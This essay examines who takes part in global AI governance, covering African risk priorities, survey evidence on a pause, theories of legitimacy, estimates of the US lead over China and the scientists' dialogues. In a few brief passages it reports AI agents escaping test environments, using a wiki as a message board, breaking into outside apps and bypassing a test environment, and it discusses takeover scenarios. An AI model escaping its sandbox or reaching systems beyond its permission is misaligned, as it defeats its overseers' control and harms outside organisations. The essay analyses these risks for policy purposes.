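Segun and colleagues want both safety and capacity, which the consultation presented as rival priorities. The 25 researchers and practitioners, most of them at African institutions, define AI safety as concern with significant threats from AI to the security of humanity and the environment. Under this definition, safety research could include mass unemployment or a data centre that uses up a town's water, as well as uncontrollable models.

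The paper sorts risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks, as does the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio. It differs from the Western debate mostly in its examples. Under malicious use, it discusses governments as well as criminals. Activists in Zimbabwe fear that the authorities will use facial-recognition cameras in Bulawayo against the opposition, and police in Uganda credited such cameras with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects. The paper also covers altered audio clips during Kenya's 2022 election and deepfakes that inflamed ethnic conflict during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region.

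Segun and colleagues also count foreign influence among the risks. Huawei planned to invest $430 million in African data centres, and Microsoft is expanding its cloud services on the continent with G42, an Emirati company. Segun and colleagues worry that African regulators will have little control over systems owned by American and Chinese companies. They see China as one of the powers that dominate the technology, although Chinese officials often present their country as a fellow member of the Global South.

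Not all of this evidence concerns AI. One case is the Nigerian government's request for access to Twitter so that it could delete posts, which is ordinary censorship. In another, rumours led people to attack health workers during Ebola outbreaks in 2018 and 2020, before text generators were widely used. These cases show how vulnerable a country can be to disinformation, but not how much AI adds to the problem.

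The African Union, which has 55 member states, adopted a broad definition of risk in its AI strategy of July 2024. Okolo and Raji describe four categories:

| Category of risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Environmental | Electronic waste, carbon emissions, threats to the water supply from data centres |
| System-level | Data protection, bias, discrimination |
| Structural | Unemployment, intellectual property, gender inequality, unequal access to AI |
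| African values | Misinformation, damage to human rights and democracy, loss of indigenous knowledge and cultural identity |

The African Union's strategy has no separate category for loss of control over advanced AI, the main subject of the pause letter. Its last category resembles the cultural risks in China's AI Safety Governance Framework, though the African Union includes damage to democracy and the Chinese committee lists threats to the state's ideology. The strategy is not binding, and about 13 African countries had their own AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025.

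Segun and colleagues propose a five-part plan: policies that protect the human rights of the people most exposed to economic harm, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly forum on AI safety and security at the African Union. Only 26.8% of the African states they assessed had done anything concrete about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

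The language tests show why Africans might find dangers that others miss. If a model refuses to give instructions for a poison in English but provides them in Hausa, only a tester who knows Hausa will notice. Chan and colleagues cite a similar failure in image recognition. Models trained on two widely used collections of photographs identified grooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan less accurately than grooms from the United States, which a developer who tested only on American weddings would have missed.

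Chan and colleagues also discuss people who take part in AI development without any say in it. Workers who labelled data for Samasource, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa, earned around $8 a day, and the company made $19 million in 2019. Their pay and working conditions are a harm of building AI, so tests of the finished model would not detect it.

The African concerns do get some discussion, though. The UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report both cover job disruption and threats to people's autonomy, according to Tanner and colleagues. The panel also argued that the divide between countries comes from unequal power to influence how AI develops, not just from unequal access. Eight of its 40 members are African nationals, which may have helped get this argument into its report. But the General Assembly had asked the panel to study opportunities as well as risks, so a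 panel with fewer Africans might have covered much the same topics.

### How much nationality explains

These examples might suggest that Africans worry about jobs, the Chinese about stability and Americans about extinction. If so, a more balanced mix of participants would automatically produce a more balanced agenda. The surveys on a pause in AI development help test this assumption, because people in China and the United States were asked a similar question.

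Among those who took a side, 45% of Corvino and Li's Chinese students supported a pause, compared with 67% of American adults in the Rethink Priorities survey and up to 76% in YouGov's. The size of this effect depends on how much of the total variation in answers lies between the two countries. For groups of equal size, the variation between them is the square of half the difference in support. The total variation is average support multiplied by average opposition:

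Share between countries = (0.11)² / (0.56 × 0.44) = 0.049

Country therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation when the students are compared with the Rethink Priorities sample, and about 10% when they are compared with YouGov's highest figure. The other 90–95% is disagreement among people in the same country. Among those who took a side, a randomly chosen Chinese student and a randomly chosen American from the Rethink Priorities survey would disagree about a pause 52% of the time. Two of the Chinese students would disagree 50% of the time, so knowing that the other person is American does very little to help a student predict whether they will disagree.

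Even the 5% may overstate the effect of nationality, because the samples and questions also differed. The students were more worried about AI's effects on everyday life, but country again explains only about 6% of the variation in those answers.

Occupation also seems to matter. In Zeng Yi's survey, opposition to a pause was 15 points higher among people who worked on large models than among all respondents. That gap within one country is not much smaller than the 22-point gap between the Chinese students and the American adults in the Rethink Priorities survey. The main split in the UN consultation was between governments and other kinds of organisation. An organiser who invited only AI engineers, even from 50 countries, could easily hear less disagreement than one who invited engineers, nurses and trade unionists from a single country.

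The NeurIPS dispute also divided Chinese researchers. Some refused to help review papers, while Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the organising committee, wrote, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." He wanted a more equal system for evaluating research, close to what the societies demanded, but he was helping to run the conference they had boycotted.

Small differences between individuals can still become large ones between governments. If each country held a referendum and people voted like the survey respondents who took a side, a pause would lose in China with 45% of the vote and win in the United States with 67%. Their delegates would then arrive at a summit with opposite instructions, even though at least a third of voters in each country agreed with the other side.

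## What unequal participation does to legitimacy and effect

Suppose the two delegations compromised and announced a pause for the whole world. The government of Kenya could object that nobody had consulted it, which would call the pause's legitimacy into question. A laboratory that had no part in the talks could keep training its next model, which would make the pause less effective. These problems need different remedies, because far more countries would have to live with a pause than could undermine it.

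### What makes a rule legitimate

A rule has normative legitimacy if its makers are justified in claiming that others should follow it, and sociological legitimacy if the people and governments concerned believe that its makers are justified. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane applied this distinction to global institutions in 2006. Chinese officials could reject a fair limit on training runs because they thought it was an American trick, and a badly biased limit could go unchallenged because hardly anyone it affected had read it.

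Buchanan and Keohane asked that a global body avoid serious injustice, do better than the feasible alternatives, follow its own procedures, and keep the consent of democratic states. They did not expect it to be democratic in the way a national parliament is.

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy, and scholars of the European Union adopted the distinction. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* describes them as participation by the people (input) and effectiveness for the people (output). She added a third, throughput, for the process between input and output. It covers how competently, openly and accountably officials make decisions, and whether they include and listen to the groups concerned.

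A committee of engineers that set an excellent safety standard in a closed room would have output legitimacy but little input or throughput legitimacy. Publishing its drafts and answering objections would improve its throughput legitimacy, but the public still would not have chosen its members. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that good throughput cannot replace input or output, but that an institution cannot do without it.

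### A pause requested by a mostly Western list

The pause letter does worst on input legitimacy because the Future of Life Institute had settled the wording beforehand, so nearly everyone could only sign or not sign. Reporters and researchers have identified six of the 31,810 signatories as being in China. A more balanced list would have shown wider agreement, but it would not have given the additional signatories any say in the text.

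The letter's process was better in some respects. The institute published the full text, answered critics within days and removed false signatures. However, a laboratory that objected to the GPT-4 threshold had no procedure for changing it. The labs and independent experts were to write the safety protocols during the pause, but the letter did not specify who would choose the experts.

The pause never happened, so its effects are hypothetical. A successful pause could have protected people in Wuhan and Lagos who had no say in it. But if Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much, it would have achieved little even if the people who signed the call for it had been perfectly representative.

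An open letter arguably needs no mandate, because it governs nobody, just as someone who smells gas doesn't need the neighbours' permission to say so. This is a good defence of the extinction statement, which mostly raised an alarm. The pause letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop. It was still legitimate to ask for this, but the people a moratorium would affect can expect governments to consult them before imposing one.

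On this view, an appeal with a one-sided list of signatories can still be legitimate, but a government can't treat the signatures as the consent of people who did not sign. The organisers weaken their position if they write as though they had that consent.

In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) makes a similar complaint about Matthijs Maas's scholarly book on global AI governance, which uses the word "we" more than 400 times, often to say what "we" should do. Chesterman replies that the states and companies able to act have different kinds of power, and may have little reason to use them for a common purpose. He worked on one attempt to broaden participation, as principal researcher for the UN advisory body that counted the countries absent from AI initiatives.

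### A say for those who bear the risk

The strongest case for wider participation starts from what political theorists call the principle of affected interests, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. If an AI system built in the United States or China could cause a global catastrophe, about four-fifths of the people at risk live outside both countries.

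The World Internet Conference study applies this reasoning to governments. It argues that single countries struggle to control AI because it crosses borders, yet "no nation can remain unaffected". It concludes that the United Nations should be at the centre of a global system. That conclusion does not follow from the premise alone, since governments could also consult everyone through another body. The conclusion also suits China, which has long preferred the UN as the main forum.

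Some of the harm already crosses borders. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments. The agents used a German software wiki as a message board and got into a parks app belonging to the Australian state of New South Wales. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. These harms were small, but Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, which would affect a hospital in Nairobi as much as one in Boston.

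Slowing down would harm outsiders too. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. If he is right, people in every country would die because of a long enough delay, and patients waiting for a cure would have as good a claim to a say as people who fear the technology. The principle therefore supports asking more people, but does not favour a pause over its alternatives.

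The objection that too few countries have asked for a pause applies equally to a decision to continue training. Chesterman points out that a small number of private companies decide what to build at the frontier, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. These companies do not consult people in places such as Lagos either.

The principle is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what the decision is about. A limit just above GPT-4 would probably have stopped no training run in China in March 2023, but a lower one might have stopped several. By choosing the threshold, the organisers helped determine which laboratories had a stake in the decision, before any of those laboratories could claim a say in it.

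It also doesn't settle how much say each person should have. Extinction would kill everyone, which suggests giving people equal weight and makes the world's population the natural group to compare participants with. But the revenue lost in a pause would come mostly from a few companies and their staff. A say could also mean anything from a chance to comment to a veto. If every affected government had a veto, hardly any rule would pass, and the companies would go on deciding by default. Consultation avoids this, but governments that can only comment may be ignored.

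### Whom a delegate speaks for

A seat for China usually goes to the Chinese government or to someone it tolerates. People in China cannot vote that government out, so the delegate might not represent them. Buchanan and Keohane gave special weight to the consent of democratic states for this reason.

The surveys partly support the objection. The Tsinghua and Peking University students were split over a pause, and a single delegate could not represent both sides. But the same is true of democracies. Most American adults who took a side in the 2023 polls wanted a pause, yet Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*).

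The years and the questions differ, so this comparison does not prove that Trump misrepresented his voters. Americans also have the advantage of being able to replace a president who misrepresents them. But if the Chinese government were left out, Chinese citizens would have no representative, unless the organisers found scientists, trade unions or survey respondents to speak for some of them.

The Chinese government's agreement also matters because the government can make Chinese laboratories comply, which an independent professor from Wuhan cannot do, however well she represents her neighbours.

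### Whether a small group should go first

Many people who accept all this would still start with a few capable states, because universal bodies are slow. Chesterman writes that when governments discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, they had neither the appetite nor the money for an ambitious new institution. Maas is willing to let small groups of like-minded states settle norms first. Amodei goes further and argues that because laws take time, companies should set standards among themselves in the meantime, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

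The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, makes the argument in more detail in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group thinks the US government could order its companies to slow down almost immediately. One option would require them to use 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making their models more capable. An agreement with China would take longer, partly because the two countries would have to find auditors they both trusted.

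If the danger is close, the need for speed is a strong argument for letting a small group of countries act without the rest. A government that sees a disaster coming should not wait for 193 countries to agree before it restrains companies on its own territory, which it clearly has the right to do. Acting as a small group is harder to justify when the group writes rules for others, or when its members gain from the rules they write.

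Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the second problem with Amodei's proposal. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is leading the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company's stake in the race is a reason to have someone else check its safety rules, even if those rules are sound, and Amodei's plan for outside evaluators partly provides that check.

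Rules made by a small group can also bind countries that never joined. Okolo and Raji describe the Brussels Effect, the spread of European Union regulations to other countries. Many countries outside Europe modelled their data protection laws on the EU's. Critics in poorer countries complain that such rules do not fit their economies and that their regulators lack the means to enforce them. If an AI agreement among rich democracies spread in the same way, other countries would have to follow rules they had no part in discussing.

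An effective pause and a legitimate one therefore need different participants. By the UN panel's figures, the United States and China hold about 90% of the known computing power of the largest AI supercomputers. A pause that bound only those two could achieve most of what a universal one would, but it would leave the other 191 UN member states with almost no input. Kumari asks whether the rest of the world can have a say if two powers set the pace. Including China would make a slowdown far more effective without giving Kenya any more influence.

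### Does inclusion make people accept a decision?

Researchers can test whether participation makes people more willing to accept an organisation, which is a question about sociological legitimacy. In a survey experiment, they randomly vary what they tell respondents about the organisation and compare how legitimate each group finds it.

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) surveyed population samples in four countries in different parts of the world about international bodies that deal with economics, security and climate. Both how an organisation made decisions and what it achieved affected people's judgement of it. Democratic qualities, fairness and expertise mattered in both respects. More of these qualities mattered for economic bodies than for security bodies, and the fewest mattered for climate bodies.

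This supports the idea that an inclusive process can win acceptance, but suggests it cannot make up for poor results. The researchers did not study AI, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies there. Limits on AI training partly resemble both arms control and climate policy, the two fields where fewer qualities made a difference.

Such results are also hard to apply to open letters, because respondents in an experiment learn how a body works from the researcher. An engineer in Hangzhou is unlikely to calculate China's share of 31,810 signatures. She is more likely to read about an appeal in a newspaper, which may describe it as American regardless of who signed. Chinese commentators judged the 2026 appeals partly by who had written them, so origin matters to at least some people, but that does not show how many would have changed their minds if more Chinese people had signed.

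### How long a partial slowdown can last

Amodei has given the best-known argument about the effect of leaving China out. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if American laws slowed American companies. By September 2026 he still wanted a limited slowdown. In an essay quoted by Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, he wrote that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have". If they slow down by more than that, he expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to overtake them.

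Simple arithmetic shows what this implies. Let L be the lead in months, and let participants work at a fraction s of full speed while outsiders work at full speed. Each month outsiders make one month's worth of progress and participants make s, so the lead shrinks by 1 − s. It is gone after T months:

T = L / (1 − s)

If participants slow to half speed, a four-month lead lasts 4 / 0.5 = 8 months. At three-quarters speed it lasts 16 months, and if they stop completely it lasts four.

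A gentle slowdown gains no more time than a halt. After eight months at half speed, participants have made four months' worth of progress, so they are four months behind where they would otherwise have been, just as they would be after a four-month halt. Whatever the value of s, the delay when the lead runs out is (1 − s) × T, which equals L. Participants can choose how to spread the delay, but they cannot gain more than L months without falling behind.

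Amodei writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. On the simple model, a slowdown without China could provide that time only if the American lead were at least 12 months, and most estimates of the lead are shorter.

The same formula applies to any company that does not take part, including an American one. Suppose that three companies slow to half speed and a fourth, one month behind them, does not. The fourth will catch up after two months, long before a Chinese company that started seven months behind. In an interview with two Carnegie Endowment researchers, published as *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht makes the related point that if one major developer defects, the world faces almost as much risk as before. The number of participating companies is therefore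 a poor guide to a slowdown's effect, and the lead over the nearest non-participant is a better one.

### When outsiders learn from the leaders

In the simple model, outsiders keep going at full speed. That is doubtful, because Chinese laboratories learn a great deal from American models. They can distil those models and use methods that American researchers discovered first. If the leaders slowed down, the others would have less to learn from.

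Let d be the share of outsiders' progress that depends on the leaders. When the leaders drop to a fraction s of full speed, that share slows with them, and the lead lasts longer:

T = L / ((1 − d) × (1 − s))

If half of China's progress depends on American work, an American slowdown to half speed would slow China to three-quarters speed. The American lead would then shrink by a quarter of a month each month, so a four-month lead would last 16 months instead of eight. The delay gained would rise from four months to eight.

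The AI Futures Project estimates that the raw US lead is 4–8 months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The catch-up time after a halt, T, is L / (1 − d), where L is the raw lead, so these estimates imply that d is between one-third and two-thirds. A delay of about 12 months would just reach the lower end of what Amodei hopes for.

Parrack's estimates for the research organisation Forethought fit this range. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which may let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. A Chinese laboratory working alone would then move at 1/1.9, or 53%, of the American speed. If it has kept pace anyway, copying would account for the other 47%. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates are rough and the model leaves out much of what determines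 progress.

The value of d is also unlikely to stay constant. After a halt, Chinese companies could keep distilling existing American models for months, so they might slow down very little at first. Once they had caught up, they would have nothing left to copy and would have to rely on their own research, so overtaking could be much slower than catching up.

Amodei would rather prevent the copying. In the same model, with d at one-half, Chinese companies cut off from American work would move at half speed. If American companies also slowed to half speed, the lead would never shrink. This is the best case for his proposals on distillation, but it assumes that they work completely and Chinese researchers find no other way to make up the loss.

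Theft would have the opposite effect. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal finished models, because China could then gain most of that lead overnight. He and the AI Futures Project argue that a slowdown would give companies time to improve their security. Companies that used this time well might end up with a more secure lead than if they had raced. The formula excludes this possibility because it holds L fixed.

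### How large the lead is

Estimates of the American lead vary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many tests into a capability index. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives a lead of "at least several months" and calls such estimates necessarily uncertain.

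According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index reported that the performance gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed" and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. This conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that the frontier was always American, so Stanford and Epoch AI must be measuring it differently.

The Stanford figure of 2.7% for March 2026 is harder to compare because it is a difference in scores, not in time. If, hypothetically, the best score rose by 5% a year, a 2.7% gap would equal more than six months of progress. A small gap in performance can therefore still mean a useful lead in time.

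Converting scores into months introduces further errors, because the result depends on the method. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by eight index points, or four months. This compares open and closed models, not countries. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an eight-point gap would equal almost seven months, not four.

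Estimates of the lag differ partly because companies release models at intervals. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in September, and the best American model scored 149 in January and 152 in May. Matching the Chinese model to the weaker January model gives a lag of eight months, which is too long, while matching it to the stronger May model gives four, which is too short. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' scores and measure the distance between them. CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models, so better unreleased ones on either side could change the result.

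The range matters a great deal for a slowdown. The table applies the two formulas to an American slowdown to half speed:

| Lead in months | Lasts, if outsiders are independent | Delay gained | Lasts, if half their progress depends on the leaders | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Epoch AI's minimum) | 8 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 7 (Epoch AI's average) | 14 | 7 | 28 | 14 |
| 14 (Epoch AI's maximum) | 28 | 14 | 56 | 28 |
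| 24 (Anthropic's upper hope for 2028) | 48 | 24 | 96 | 48 |

The last row depends on policy. In May 2026, Anthropic argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12–24 months by stopping chip smuggling, distillation and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Such a lead would provide the extra year or two even if Chinese companies were fully independent, but nobody had one when Amodei proposed the slowdown.

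If officials believed the lead (L) was eight months when it was really four, they might plan for 16 months at half speed, but the lead would be gone after eight. The AI Futures Project suggests speeding up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. This would work only if somebody noticed in time, which is hard when two ways of measuring the same gap can differ by three months.

### How much of a lead is enough

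The calculation so far holds only if participants let their lead fall to zero, which few American officials would accept. If they insisted on keeping at least M months, only the rest of the lead would be available, and the slowdown without any copying would last (L − M) / (1 − s) months. With a seven-month lead, half speed could last eight months if the minimum were three months, but only two if it were six.

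Amodei gives no value for M in the passages Qian quotes. On a trip to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a larger lead how large a lead would be enough, and none seemed to have a clear answer. She concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", and quotes Amodei's own wish to keep the lead "as large as possible". If officials took that literally, M would rise with L and the time for a slowdown would never come.

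Qian thinks anxiety about China depends less on measured capability than on impressions of Chinese strength in other areas. She examines several of these and finds them mostly irrelevant to a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry accounts for almost two-thirds of its consumption, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese laboratories lack. Well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. These points make a sudden collapse of the American lead less likely, but they don't establish how large it should be.

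In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead should cover, and for how long. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he does not see how having a marginally better model would lead to military domination, since manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. A country could be seven months ahead on a general index but much less far ahead in the ability its generals care about most.

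Amodei would find it hard to justify a precise number, since nobody knows how quickly a small lead could become a decisive one. He could still describe a sufficient lead in terms that others could check, such as enough time for American companies to patch their software before a Chinese model could attack it.

Parrack's argument implies that M could be close to zero. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. He argues that even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers and still outnumber China in defence. His calculation depends on export controls holding. The argument also concerns American security, so it offers little to a reader in Beijing.

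### Widening the lead or slowing the others

A longer slowdown needs either a larger lead or slower outsiders. If the participants work at half speed and the outsiders don't copy them, a four-month lead lasts eight months. Doubling the lead would extend this to 16 months, as would persuading the outsiders to slow down by a quarter. If the outsiders agreed to the same speed as the participants, the lead would not shrink, and the slowdown could last as long as both sides kept to it.

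The AI Futures Project sees the same difference. It expects an American slowdown to gain about a year at most, but thinks an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. To illustrate the limits of acting alone, the group gives a hypothetical example in which racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. In that example, careful American regulation keeps the country ahead of China but still leaves a risk of around 40%.

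An agreement would also have to be verifiable. Leicht says the industry has not yet agreed on what "paced" development would mean, and Singer describes the science of verification as nascent. Washington and Beijing would have little reason to trust each other's promises to slow by a quarter if inspectors could not measure the slowdown.

The two routes can also conflict. Export controls may lengthen the US lead, but they make it harder to get Beijing to accept an agreement, and commentators there already described Amodei's plan as containment. Anthropic argues the opposite, that the prospects for working with China on safety are best when the United States has a large advantage. A country that is far behind may well have more to gain from a deal, but it may also suspect that the deal will keep it behind. Anthropic's paper offers no evidence about which consideration would matter more to Chinese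 leaders.

Singer thinks China's rejection in September probably reflects geopolitics and is not permanent. He expects it may change as Chinese companies see more signs of potentially catastrophic risk in their own models. If he is right, incidents like the one in August, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a British test environment, may do more to bring China into an agreement than another few months of American lead.

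## Dialogues and institutions meant to widen participation

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI dialogue between their governments. By then, Chinese and Western scientists had been meeting for almost three years to discuss catastrophic AI risk. In that time there had also been four government summits, a UN panel and a new Chinese-led organisation. Organisers invited individuals to the scientists' meetings and states to the summits, while the UN spread the seats on its panel across the world's regions.

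All three methods can be judged by whether they added people who would otherwise have been missing, whether those people changed the text, and whether any government or company then acted differently. It is easy to show that people were added, but much harder to show that a government or company acted differently as a result, because a government may adopt an idea it already had.

### Five meetings of scientists

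The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings where scientists and former officials speak for themselves, not for their governments. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Yaqin convened the first in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The non-profit Safe AI Forum supports the series and, according to IDAIS, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. The organisers and their local partners choose the guests.

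| Meeting | Main demands | Signatories based in China |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, a third of AI research budgets for safety | 4 of 19 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | 13 of 25 |
| Venice, September 2024 | An international body for emergencies, proof of safety from developers, global research funds | 12 of 33 |
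| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory testing, red lines that others can verify, systems designed to be safe from the start | At least Fu Ying; Yao, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen attended |
| London, 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | At least Yao and Zhang Yaqin |

The Oxford figures come from *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release by CHAI, a Berkeley research centre that helped organise the meeting. Four of 19 is 21%, which is 1.2 times China's share of the world population (R = 1.2). In Beijing the ratio was about 3. The organisers succeeded in their aim of bringing the two sides together.

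The dialogues did much less to widen participation from other regions. Apart from two people in Singapore, nearly all the other signatories of the first three statements worked in North America or Europe, and none was listed with an institution in Africa, Latin America or India.

The same few Chinese scientists sign repeatedly. The 29 signatures from China on the first three statements come from only 17 people, eight of whom account for 20 of the signatures. Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed all three statements. Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield did too, so the core Western group is not much more varied.

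Having some of the same people attend every year is useful because they can continue earlier discussions. But Yao, Zeng and Xue also lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, and three of the four regulars signed at least one of the American appeals. Much of the visible contact between Chinese and Western safety researchers therefore goes through perhaps half a dozen people. Several of them are senior, and a dispute with their own government could close several channels at once.

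### The executives who signed in Beijing

The Beijing statement drew senior figures from Chinese AI companies, a group that the Western appeals never attracted. They include Zhang Peng, the founder and chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai); Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok; and the chief executive of RealAI. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, later signed the Venice statement. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, was the only person from the American frontier companies to sign any of the first three statements.

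The statement called for a ban on developing AI that can improve itself autonomously, which goes further than a six-month pause. A Chinese chief executive signed it in March 2024, whereas none had signed the pause letter a year earlier. He signed in China, alongside senior Chinese scientists, and on the second day of the meeting the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads. This fits the view that political risk had kept companies from signing the pause letter. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the banned systems did not yet exist, so no company had to stop any work.

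Chinese participants also helped write these texts, whereas signatories of the pause letter could not help draft it. Outsiders cannot easily tell which sentences the Chinese participants changed. In the English version of the Oxford statement, the scientists believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while the Chinese version uses 将, which normally means "will". Chinese readers therefore got the more alarming text, though this may only be a translator's choice.

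### Looking for traces in policy

Any effect on policy is most likely to be found in Beijing, where officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to the organisers. Six months later the standards committee TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned of AI that copies itself and seeks power, both of which were on the scientists' list.

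The dates weaken this link. TC260's earlier standard for generative AI, which already contained a similar warning, came out at the end of February 2024, about ten days before the scientists met. The officials may have liked the statement because it agreed with their own text. The scientists could still have helped officials who wanted to go further, but no published evidence shows this.

Zhipu may be a second example of a dialogue's influence. In May 2024, two months after its chief executive signed the red lines, it became the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul safety commitments at the time. The Beijing meeting may have made it easier for Zhipu to sign the commitments, or the company may have been willing to sign such texts anyway.

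Other demands seem to have had no effect. In Oxford, the scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, but none is known to have promised this. By the Venice meeting, the third had become an eventual target for a set of independent global funds, with contributions from states, philanthropists and companies.

Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* prints the Venice recommendations in full. Under these, developers would have to submit a "safety case", a documented argument that their system has a low probability of causing harm, as engineers do in other dangerous industries. Once a model passed an early-warning threshold, states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training. The proposed international body could later make market access depend on compliance.

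Gardels compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onwards and helped prepare several arms control treaties. The first treaty he lists, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, came six years after the first conference. The AI dialogues are half that age, so it is early to call them a failure. But the comparison is a little generous to them. Governments owned the nuclear weapons that the Pugwash scientists wanted to limit, whereas companies own most of the systems that worry the AI scientists, and the dialogues have drawn few people from the largest companies.

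The London declaration of 2026 is narrower than its predecessors. According to Tsinghua University, it warns that, on current trends, groups with minimal technical skill will gain some of states' cyberattack abilities within a year. A few months later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as possible subjects for talks with China, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These subjects overlap closely with the declaration's, but OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in between, so Bessent probably did not need the declaration to recognize the problem.

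### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, Singapore hosted more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including Chinese academics and staff of the main American laboratories. Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin sat on the organising committee with Bengio and Russell. The resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities sorts technical problems into three groups: assessing a system's risks, building it so that it can be trusted, and keeping control of it after release.

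The document asks researchers to work on these problems, without asking any company to stop anything. It focuses on subjects in which rivals have a shared interest, such as ways of verifying what a model can do, since neither side gains from the other's accident. That probably made it easier for people from competing laboratories to take part. It also makes the document's effect on what laboratories do almost impossible to measure, because a laboratory in Shanghai that studies the monitoring of AI agents today might well have done so anyway.

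### The UN panel and its older rival

Anyone could apply for the UN's scientific panel. The Secretary-General then proposed 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, grew out of the Bletchley summit and used a different procedure. For its first full edition, in January 2025, 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member of an advisory panel, while a separate group of experts wrote the report and had full discretion over its content. China nominated Zeng Yi. China's one seat in 33 gives R = 0.18 relative to population, compared with 0.29 on the UN panel. Nominees of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda made up 9% of the advisers, while African nationals make up 20% of the UN panel.

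The UN procedure clearly added people, but it is less clear that they changed the text, because the two reports list much the same risks. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 expert discussion whose participants noticed this similarity in subjects from labour markets to biosecurity. One reason may be that the two groups shared a chair, but a more likely one is that they reviewed the same research, most of it from the same few countries.

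Participants in the same discussion said that the safety report's three categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law and influence incident tracking. Their remarks are anonymous and give no examples, so this is second-hand evidence. It is still the clearest influence on Chinese policy that anyone has claimed for an international expert text. The body behind the report has only one Chinese seat among its advisers, which suggests that a country can adopt useful categories even if few of its people helped develop them.

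### A panel that will not recommend

Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations in the panel's first report, arguing that these would politicise the panel's role of providing evidence. They also had little choice, since the General Assembly had asked for a summary that was relevant to policy but did not prescribe it. The safety report follows the same rule.

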